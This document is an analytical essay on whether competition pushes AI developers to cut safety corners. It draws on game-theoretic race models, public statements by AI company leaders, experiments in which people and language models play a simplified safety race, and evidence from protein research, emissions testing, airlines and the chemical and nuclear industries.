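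Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger over the whole period before a company would accept it. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard rate added up over time, and counts a fall of 0.01 as 1%. A single pace rule for all three companies, designed to maximise their combined value, would allow a month's delay in return for a fall of just 0.25%. This is the cost of waiting a month for the money at a discount rate of 3% a year.

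A company that is racing requires a fall of about 8.3%, which has three parts:

- Discounting, or wanting the money sooner, accounts for 0.25%.
- Harm to the other companies accounts for 0.50%. Each company counts only its own third of the combined loss, so it needs three times as large a fall to justify the same delay.
- The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5%.

This makes the prize look like nearly the whole explanation, but its importance depends on how one measures it. The table shows how the companies' choices change when Gan removes one source of pressure at a time.

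| What drives the companies | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three pressures | 50% | 75% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| Contest remains, but each company counts all the harm its own research does | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule for all three companies | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. It closes only 39% if the companies already count the harm they do to one another, and the average of the two figures is 65%. The order matters because the two pressures, the contest and the uncounted harm, multiply each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger.

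Gan assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, then works out how strong the contest must be to make them do so, rather than measuring the contest in a real market. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a 25% chance instead, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below about 12%, discounting and harm to the other companies are enough to explain the assumed speed without the contest. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, although those estimates don't assume development at full speed. The finding that the two pressures multiply each other is therefore more reliable than any particular percentage.

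Gan also finds that the chance of catastrophe rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the overall risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. In Polborn's model, all the players share one unknown danger point, so an extra player at the same level adds no risk. For AI, whether another company adds risk probably depends on whether companies would make the same mistake or different ones.

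### What the results depend on

The danger is greatest when there is a single winner. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team loses a share *e* of the value of winning if its rival wins safely. If second place is worth nine-tenths as much as first, *e* is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for full precautions. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49% if arriving early matters half as much to who wins the prize. Several AI companies now sell similar systems to many of the same customers, and Askell and colleagues pointed out that followers sometimes do better than leaders. But a developer that expects the first very capable system to end the competition will behave as if there were one winner, even if that expectation is wrong.

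The models also assume that safety always slows development. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each extra unit of safety takes exactly one unit off a team's score. Real precautions cause very different amounts of delay. Competition is a poor explanation for skipping a quick check like the one Knight Capital missed, but a more convincing one for skipping months of testing before a release.

Research can also make safety easier to achieve. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to the same speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. The extra speed cancels about a quarter of the improvement, a milder version of the effect that Stafford and colleagues describe. In this model, a precaution that is easier to implement still makes the race safer, but by less than a laboratory test of the precaution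 would suggest.

Finally, most of these developers make one decision and cannot change it. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* each choose a safety level once, and Gan's companies choose a research share and keep it throughout. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Racing to Ruin* that developers in a race like the one in *Racing to the Precipice* cannot watch a rival and respond. Real AI companies release new models every few months and study each other's closely. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow. In some theoretical models where rivals can respond, such as the one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a high enough risk of disaster rules out permanent racing.

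## When can rivals hold back without being forced to?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms that can respond to each other would hold back purely for profit, with no law or contract requiring it.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

Each firm in the model picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety research has reached, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The danger depends only on the firm in front, so the other can't reduce it by being careful. Even if the leader stops, its existing systems remain dangerous until safety research catches up.

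In the model, a firm that races raises its own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*, so if both race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace, meaning they keep exactly level with safety research, their profits grow at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they face no danger.

Pacing can last because a firm gains little by breaking away. If one firm pulls ahead, the other races until it is level again. Each sees the other's progress at once and both have the same top speed, so the firm that broke away starts a race without building a useful lead. A firm benefits from breaking away only if it would be better off with both racing than with both pacing.

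Fudenberg and Koh find three cases, depending on the hazard rate beyond the threshold:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that start level with safety research won't pace for good.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

The two cutoffs measure what a firm gives up by slowing down. When both firms slow from full speed to *g*, each loses (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth from its own progress, but gets (1 − *g*)*β* back because its rival is slower too. A firm that slows down alone gets nothing back, so only a greater danger makes this worthwhile. (The formulas are for a constant hazard. If the danger grows as the leader gets further ahead of safety research, the paper uses the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.)

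### A worked example

Take a discount rate of 0.3 a year, profit growth of 0.2 a year when both firms race, and safety research that moves half as fast as a racing firm, so that *g* is 0.5. Values are in years of current profit. If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.1 a year, and each firm's future is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1), or 5. If both race, it is worth

1/(0.3 − 0.2 + hazard) = 1/(0.1 + hazard)

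The two are equal at a hazard of 0.1, which means a chance of disaster of nearly 10% a year.

This calculation shows which joint outcome both firms would prefer, but neither firm can choose for the other, so the equilibrium cutoffs have to come from the paper's formulas. The lower cutoff is also 0.1, because breaking away from pacing leads directly to a joint race. The upper cutoff depends only on *α*, and is 0.2 when *α* is 0.4.

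| Hazard rate per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 4 | 5 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 5 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.15, both firms would prefer to pace, but they can still end up racing if each expects the other to. If the firms start level, a firm that expects its rival to race regardless gains nothing by holding back, because the rival will pass the threshold anyway. A firm slightly ahead could delay the danger until its rival caught up, but it would give up 0.2 a year in growth to avoid a hazard of 0.15. A change in what each firm expects of the other could be enough to stop the race.

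A hazard that counts as low in this model would alarm most people. At a hazard of 0.09, both firms prefer to race, even though racing brings a 59% chance of disaster within ten years. They prefer it because they count only their own lost profits and discount the future heavily. The paper notes that firms would pace more readily if they also counted some of the public's losses.

Whether firms hold back also depends on where they start. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the firms have already passed the threshold. While they wait for safety research to catch up, their profits stop growing and the danger continues. By the paper's formulas, they would wait if catching up took less than about a year, but would prefer to race if it took longer. Two firms that could have paced indefinitely may therefore be unwilling to start pacing once they are about half a year of full-speed progress past the threshold.

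Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because the firms give up less growth. If *g* rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.08. But the most profitable arrangement isn't always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh show that when a firm's own progress is valuable enough, both firms can earn more by taking turns to move ahead than by pacing, even though each turn exposes them to disaster.

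### Progress that a rival can't see

Companies often use a new system internally before they announce it, as Google did with AlphaEvolve. To allow for this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay *L* between building a system and deploying it. Before deployment, the system is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor danger.

A firm can now race for a time *L* before its rival notices. By then it is ahead by (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival can never close the gap if both go at full speed. In the example, a two-year delay gives the firm a lead equal to one year of racing. At a hazard of 0.15, secretly breaking away is worth 4 with no delay, 4.7 with a two-year delay, and 5, the same as pacing, with a delay of about 3.1 years. With any longer delay, breaking away is worth more, so pacing breaks down. At a hazard of 0.11, pacing breaks down with a delay of little more than six months.

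Above the upper cutoff, both pacing and racing can continue however long the delay is. Once the firms' progress is hidden, it is an equilibrium for them all to race, no matter how great the danger.

Hidden progress also calls for a harsher response. When firms can see each other's progress, the one that fell behind can catch up and return to pacing. When they see it only after a delay and the hazard lies between the two cutoffs, pacing in the paper's model depends on the threat of a permanent race, which starts as soon as one firm sees that the other has broken away. The firms in the model never misread the evidence, but a real company might. Askell and colleagues point out that some willingness to forgive can keep a misunderstanding from permanently destroying trust.

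Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed such evaluators that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for them to have the same kind of access as employees, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and OpenAI promised to follow.

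In December, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that the companies were letting evaluators in but did not seem to be giving them everything an employee would see, partly to protect intellectual property. For pacing to work, a rival needs to know how fast the company is moving, and an evaluator could report that without revealing the company's methods.

Restraint that outsiders can't check does little to reassure a rival. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had postponed training a model. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, then objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date or would see the new one. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had told investors about a delay in a document where a false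 statement carries legal risk. A competitor would still have to trust Anthropic about how long the delay was.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues approach the question through a simpler game, in which each of two companies either develops responsibly or doesn't. A company gets *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. It believes that its rival will be responsible with probability *p*. Being responsible is then the better choice when

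*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose *a* is 10, *b* is 2, *c* is 12 and *d* is 4. A company then gains 2 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so no amount of trust in the rival makes responsibility the better choice. If *c* falls to 8, perhaps because customers avoid a company they know to be careless, responsibility is the better choice when *p* is above 50%.

The paper identifies five factors that favour cooperation, one for each term in the formula. The table starts from the second version of the example, where *c* is 8, and changes one thing at a time.

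| Factor | Change in the example | Confidence in the rival that the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Its confidence rises from 40% to 60% | 50%, which it now has |
| Shared upside | *a* rises from 10 to 12 | 33% |
| Low exposure | *b* rises from 2 to 3 | 33% |
| Low advantage | *c* falls from 8 to 6 | 33% |
| Shared downside | *d* falls from 4 to 3 | 33% |

Shared upside is the gain to both companies when both are responsible, and shared downside is the harm to both when neither is. Exposure is what a company risks by being careful when its rival isn't. Advantage is what it could gain by exploiting a careful rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's quick response keeps this advantage low, and hidden progress raises it.

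A company that gives good evidence of its own restraint makes its rival more confident and so more likely to hold back too. Distrust can spread in the same way. Two companies that are nearly level will find cooperation harder, since either could take the lead by taking slightly less care. Askell and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. If rivals believed such a promise, they would have less to fear from being careful.

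By the paper's own account, the game leaves out a good deal. Companies can be responsible to different degrees, and may cut corners without meaning to. They may also disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. But they deal with each other repeatedly, which generally makes cooperation easier than in a one-off game.

Other industries have tried to police themselves, with mixed results. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and has a better reputation. They suggest that the nuclear body may do better because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties. If so, nuclear companies are holding back only partly by choice.

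Rivals also can't just agree to slow down. Competition law is meant to stop companies from jointly restraining competition, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can pace themselves without an agreement, because each only watches the other and responds. Pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiments similarly kept prices high through the threat of retaliation. A regulator may therefore find it hard to tell whether companies that hold back together are protecting the public or their own profits.

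### Developers that would rather race

All of these arrangements assume the companies would like to go more slowly if their rivals did too. Karnofsky thinks many of them wouldn't (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025). He had joined Anthropic by then, and he has a large financial stake in the company through his wife, its president.

He accepts that joining a race is wrong when everyone would prefer to stop, just as littering is. But he says this is "not at all what's going on in AI", because some developers don't believe in the danger and others may not care about it. Somebody might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expects such people would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, since they would have a better chance of winning and could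 hire more of the researchers who want to be at the frontier. He thinks progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry.

In the worked example, Karnofsky describes a firm that puts the hazard at 0.05. It values joint racing at 6.7 and joint pacing at 5, so it will turn down an offer to pace even if it trusts the other firm completely, can see everything the other firm does and has no fear of being left behind. If both firms think this way, they race because they want to, not because they are trapped, but the people they endanger would choose differently.

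One company that is unwilling to slow down can be enough to prevent restraint, because in the model the danger depends on whichever developer is ahead. Suppose five leading developers each have an independent 80% chance of being willing to slow down if the others do. All five will be willing only about a third of the time.

Events since the interview give some evidence that the wish to slow down is more common among developers than Karnofsky thought. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Fudenberg and Koh add that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported the idea. They also mention an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

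But a company gives up little by saying yes when there is no agreement to sign. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan, and that the companies are still investing heavily in more capable systems. Even developers that want limits may want different ones. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's leaders responded within hours to Amodei's second essay on pacing, proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Amodei had asked for rules on how companies test their models and how fast they develop them.

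These public statements matter most if the danger is in the middle range, where firms race only because each expects the others to. In that range, a company could change course if it learned that a rival shared its worries. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would need evidence about the danger itself, or an unrelated reason to slow down, such as losing customers or a law that applies to everyone. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to get the risk really low without government policy.

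### Racing through a minefield

If careless developers will go ahead anyway, a careful one has to decide whether to stay in the race. Karnofsky has compared its position to racing through a minefield where a single mine could kill all the racers. A developer that runs too fast may set off a mine itself, but if it runs too slowly, someone less careful gets ahead and may set one off.

On this argument, a careful developer must keep its systems powerful enough that careless rivals can't overpower it. It can then use them to protect other people, for example by finding and fixing security holes before a dangerous system exploits them, or by speeding up safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. A developer that stayed out of the race would have no such systems.

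The argument that a careful developer should keep up with its rivals is sound if its assumptions are true, but each developer has to judge for itself whether it is the careful one. It knows its own good intentions and precautions far better than its rivals', so it is likely to overrate how safe it is compared with them. If three companies each believe they are the careful one, all three will have the same reason to keep up.

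A developer becomes more dangerous when it believes a rival's victory would be a disaster. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster takes hardly any precautions when its lead is narrow. A developer that stays at the frontier because it fears careless rivals therefore needs to limit the risks it will take to stay there. Otherwise, it will use that fear to justify almost any shortcut.

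### The race to the top

Amodei gives another reason to stay at the frontier, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay he says this means showing that a responsible practice is possible, so that rivals come under pressure to copy it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. He says that once a few candidates have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic has published. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a developer competing at the frontier is well placed to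 invent precautions that slow a product down very little and are therefore easy for others to adopt.

If recruits and customers reward a careful company even when its rivals are careless, it has less to lose by being careful and can act responsibly without trusting anyone. But the evidence for the recruitment effect is Amodei's account of his own company, Anthropic, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that someone who wants a job at Anthropic may praise a practice to fit in, which could mislead the company they turned down about how much the practice matters to recruits.

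The effect also depends on what recruits want. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic slowed down, its rivals would find it easier to hire people who want to be at the frontier and win. He and Amodei may both be right, about different people. A precaution that doesn't slow development could then attract researchers who care about safety without losing the others, whereas a real slowdown would lose some of them. Competition for staff therefore probably does more to spread precautions that don't slow development than to spread restraint. It also gives companies more reason to do what candidates can see from outside, such as publishing a safety policy, than to use their models carefully internally.

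Amodei admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In a December 2026 reply in thezvi, Mowshowitz's main objection was that Anthropic's strategy leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers this a poor exchange because he thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also pointed to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up first place and keep much of its influence.

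Mowshowitz had already criticised Anthropic's commitment to racing in January 2026. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he objected that Amodei ruled out doing much to slow AI down on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. By the autumn Amodei was calling for a slower pace himself, though he still rejected a pause. Anthropic says it has at times given up revenue and much of its lead to act on its principles, which is at least the kind of behaviour Mowshowitz was asking for.

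Whether a careful developer should stay in a race depends on how much it speeds up its rivals. Suppose a careless company working alone would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. A careful company then joins the race. Its own systems have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and if they don't, they prevent half of the disasters the careless company would otherwise cause. If the careless company doesn't change its behaviour, the total risk falls from 20% to 14.5%. But if the competition makes it hurry and its own risk rises to 35%, the total risk is nearly 22%, and everyone would have been safer if the careful company had stayed out. Joining increases the total risk if it raises the careless company's own risk above about 32%.

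## Does competition reduce caution in practice?

Researchers have tested whether competition reduces caution by having people play simplified races for money, and economists have measured how competition affected care in other kinds of work, including protein research and vehicle testing. This evidence is indirect because nobody can observe the same AI industry with and without a careful company to measure how much its presence speeds up the careless ones.

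### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Of these, 340 finished the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants raced in pairs, each running an imaginary company trying to develop a technology faster than the other player's company.

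In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took their company forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took it forward 1.5. Each player also earned 1 unit that round if both played safe, or 2 if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who finished level shared the prize.

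The winner then risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the winner's share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. Under the 90% maximum, someone who won a nine-round race with three unsafe moves had a 30% chance of losing everything. The loser kept the money from each round and faced no setback.

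Two players who always play safe for nine rounds tie and earn 59 units each. If one plays unsafe once, that player wins and earns 110.4. Even when the maximum risk of losing everything is 90%, one unsafe move carries only a 10% risk, so it raises the player's average earnings from 59 to about 99. The rival has the same incentive, and if both play unsafe throughout, they tie again but with a much higher risk of losing everything.

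Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's predictions at its main settings. The table compares these predictions with what people did.

| Maximum risk | Average earnings if both always play unsafe (nine rounds) | Unsafe moves the model predicts | Unsafe moves people made |
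|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 7 | 2% | 56% |

People responded much less to the risk than the model predicted. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90%, the comparison the researchers had planned in advance, made practically no difference. Players in a 10% condition, which was added later, chose unsafe moves more often. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two groups, and the difference in unsafe moves was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for nationality, age and similar factors. Before the race, each player had also chosen one of six coin-toss bets, ranging from very cautious to very risky, but that choice didn't predict how they raced.

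The rival's last move predicted a player's choice much better. The odds that a player chose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played unsafe as after the rival played safe. Someone who would choose unsafe half the time after a safe move would do so about 70% of the time after an unsafe one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which could help explain the difference. When the researchers gave each pair its own baseline, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds by only about a third for a player who had just played safe, and that increase could have been due to chance.

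The evidence that falling behind makes players less cautious is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. When the player had just played unsafe, each step behind appeared to lower the odds slightly. In a simpler analysis that combined these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to play unsafe, which may be because unsafe moves had put them ahead.

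The rules also encourage a losing player to take risks. Since only a winner can suffer a setback, anyone who expects to lose gives up 1.4 units a round by playing safe and gets nothing for it. By contrast, an AI company in second place can still cause an accident and suffer from it.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they hadn't planned the analyses of rivals' moves and race position. They also gave every player a rival, so the experiment can't show how careful people would have been alone. The results still suggest that a rival's safe move makes restraint more likely than an unsafe one does, which gives some support to the idea, central to Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, that competitors respond to each other.

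### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported results from seven language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. People did so 56% of the time. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The averages don't show how differently the players responded to risk. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, whereas people barely changed how they played. Changing a sentence in a model's instructions to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

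Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the experiment isn't a clean test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and a player's expected earnings only 17% of the time. The researchers didn't report results on this test for the seven models above, which may have done better.

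These results are weak evidence of how managers at a real company would behave, because managers answer to investors and staff, can talk to their competitors, and know that a bad decision may end their careers. The study is more relevant to companies that let models make decisions for them. Such a company could set its level of caution through the wording of an instruction, perhaps unintentionally, much as a few words about profit changed the prices that Fish and colleagues' pricing agents charged.

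### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out and publish each protein's three-dimensional shape. They deposit their results in the public Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality, such as the finest detail the experiment could pick out. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to test whether competition makes scientists rush.

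They first estimated how important each project would have looked beforehand. They used facts the discoverers already knew, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would receive. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a normal distribution, a typical high-promise structure is worse than about three-quarters of the low-promise ones.

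Hill and Stein checked whether important proteins are simply harder to work with by looking at structures from publicly funded groups, which aim to cover many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. If difficulty were the explanation, these groups should also have done much worse on important proteins, but their quality dropped less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey that randomly varied how much competition scientists in several fields believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these results make a good case that competition caused some of the rushing.

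Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality by publishing better versions of the same structures. But a better version usually needs a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that the first team could have done properly at lower cost.

The scientists rushed even though coming second was not disastrous. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. Theoretical models of AI races predict the most danger when the winner takes everything, but a moderate advantage for the winner seems enough to make people cut corners on quality.

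### Inspectors who compete for customers

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. For instance, a mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test. Drivers want to pass, and the garage keeps a customer who may spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

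In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle tests done at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Each extra garage within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by about 0.09 percentage points, after allowing for its make, model, age and mileage. About 7% of cars fail, so with each extra rival nearby, a garage passes roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

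The most convincing part of the study is the comparison with garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a power company. These garages have no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made little difference for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which still had to build up a customer base, were more lenient when they faced competition than established ones were.

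The effect of one extra rival is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. A garage with no close neighbour can still lose customers to one a mile away, so their study doesn't measure what would happen with no competition at all. But it does suggest that slightly reducing the number of competitors would achieve little without better enforcement.

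Carmakers seem to respond similarly to competition. A study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* compared emissions standards with what cars actually emitted, and linked fiercer competition to more cheating. It measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from.

In both cases, the people who breathe the polluted air take no part in the sale, and the driver who benefits from a lenient test has no reason to report the garage.

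### Airlines short of money

An airline has much stronger reasons to be careful, because a crash kills its own customers and crew and destroys an expensive aircraft. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines still take less care when they are short of money. She followed 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and compared each one's accidents with its profit margin in the previous year. Using earlier profits reduces the risk of mistaking losses caused by an accident for a cause of it. She also allowed for each airline's number of flights, their length, and its experience.

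Lower profits went with more accidents, especially at smaller airlines. Rose suggests possible reasons. An airline that can't borrow may put off maintenance or training. One close to bankruptcy has less to lose from a crash and may not survive long enough to benefit from a good reputation. Accidents are rare, which makes these patterns hard to measure. The average airline in her data had 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years.

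Competition could make flying more dangerous by reducing airlines' profits. The United States provided a test in 1978, when it let airlines set their own fares and choose their routes. According to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year afterwards. Better aircraft and air traffic control were making flying safer anyway, so this comparison alone can't rule out that competition slowed the improvement. However, the article also reports a study of deaths per passenger-mile that found no harm from deregulation. Rose says her results aren't an argument for or against deregulation.

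Airlines competed fiercely on fares, but the government still set and enforced safety rules, and insurers and employees also had reasons to watch for carelessness. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, calls safety arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet finds that airlines rarely compete on it openly. Market failures leave the main airlines offering much the same level of safety, although in theory some should gain by offering more. Competition on fares therefore seems to have done little harm to safety, but there is little sign that it helped.

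### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

In 1984 a toxic gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. American producers responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental practices that every member of their trade association had to adopt. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared how quickly members and other chemical companies reduced their toxic emissions from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Members improved no faster than the others, and probably more slowly.

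At the time, the association didn't require outside inspectors to check members' claims, and it had no serious penalty for members that fell short. A company could therefore save money by doing less than its share and still benefit from the programme's reputation, even though all the companies shared an interest in avoiding another Bhopal.

American nuclear operators faced a similar problem after the accident at Three Mile Island. They feared that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, a situation captured in the title of Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. The head of a badly run company has to face other chief executives who know the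 grade. INPO also has the backing of a government regulator that can shut a plant down.

It is hard to say how much INPO itself improved safety. Every American operator joined, so there are no similar plants outside the scheme to compare against, as there were for chemicals. The regulator also became stricter over the same period.

The nuclear operators also had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most were local monopolies whose prices the authorities set, so they lost no customers by helping another operator run its plant safely. INPO shows that companies can watch over each other when they share a danger, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so while competing for customers.

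### How close are these cases to AI?

The cases differ in who is harmed, who can see that someone has been careless, and whether one organisation's failure hurts its rivals.

| Case | Who suffers most | Who can see careless work, and when | Does one failure hurt the rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Scientists who rely on the result | Specialists, on publication | Hardly |
| Emissions tests | People who breathe the air | Hardly anyone, and the health effects take years | No |
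| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline | Inspectors beforehand, everyone after a crash | A little |
| Chemicals | Workers and people living nearby | Everyone after an explosion, few people with slow pollution | Yes, after a disaster |
| Nuclear power | People living nearby and the operator | Inspectors beforehand, everyone after a serious accident | Yes, it could threaten them all |

Competition pushes companies to give customers what they want. Bennett and colleagues point out that this usually improves quality, for example by making deliveries more punctual. But a lenient garage's customers also see its leniency as good service. Whether competition makes a company more careful therefore depends heavily on whether its customers want care and can recognise it.

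AI companies' customers want some kinds of care, and will leave a supplier whose model keeps writing faulty programs. But they gain almost nothing when a developer spends a month testing whether its model could help someone make a weapon, and they are worse off when a safety filter blocks a legitimate request. For these precautions, AI developers are in a position closer to that of New York's garages, because they can please customers by doing less while strangers bear most of the risk.

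Protein research is probably the closest comparison to AI developers rushing their tests before a release. Teams work on similar problems, can't easily see their rivals' progress, and gain extra rewards for being first. But most of the errors in protein research could be fixed, though this took extra resources, and anyone could check the quality scores. AI developers can also fix many faults, but not in models whose weights are already public, and outsiders can't check models that companies use only internally.

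Rose's results suggest watching companies that are running out of money, including those that have been careful in the past. A small developer that may not survive the year has less to lose from an accident. The largest AI companies can raise huge sums, which removes some of the financial pressure, but they have also promised their investors a lot of growth.

An accident at one AI company may endanger the others, as it would among nuclear operators, if it is large enough. A modest failure might instead send the company's customers to a rival. A catastrophe could bring strict rules for every company, or harm their staff along with everyone else, so each would have a strong reason to care how the others behave. The chemical industry had a similar reason after Bhopal, but its voluntary programme achieved little without inspections and penalties.

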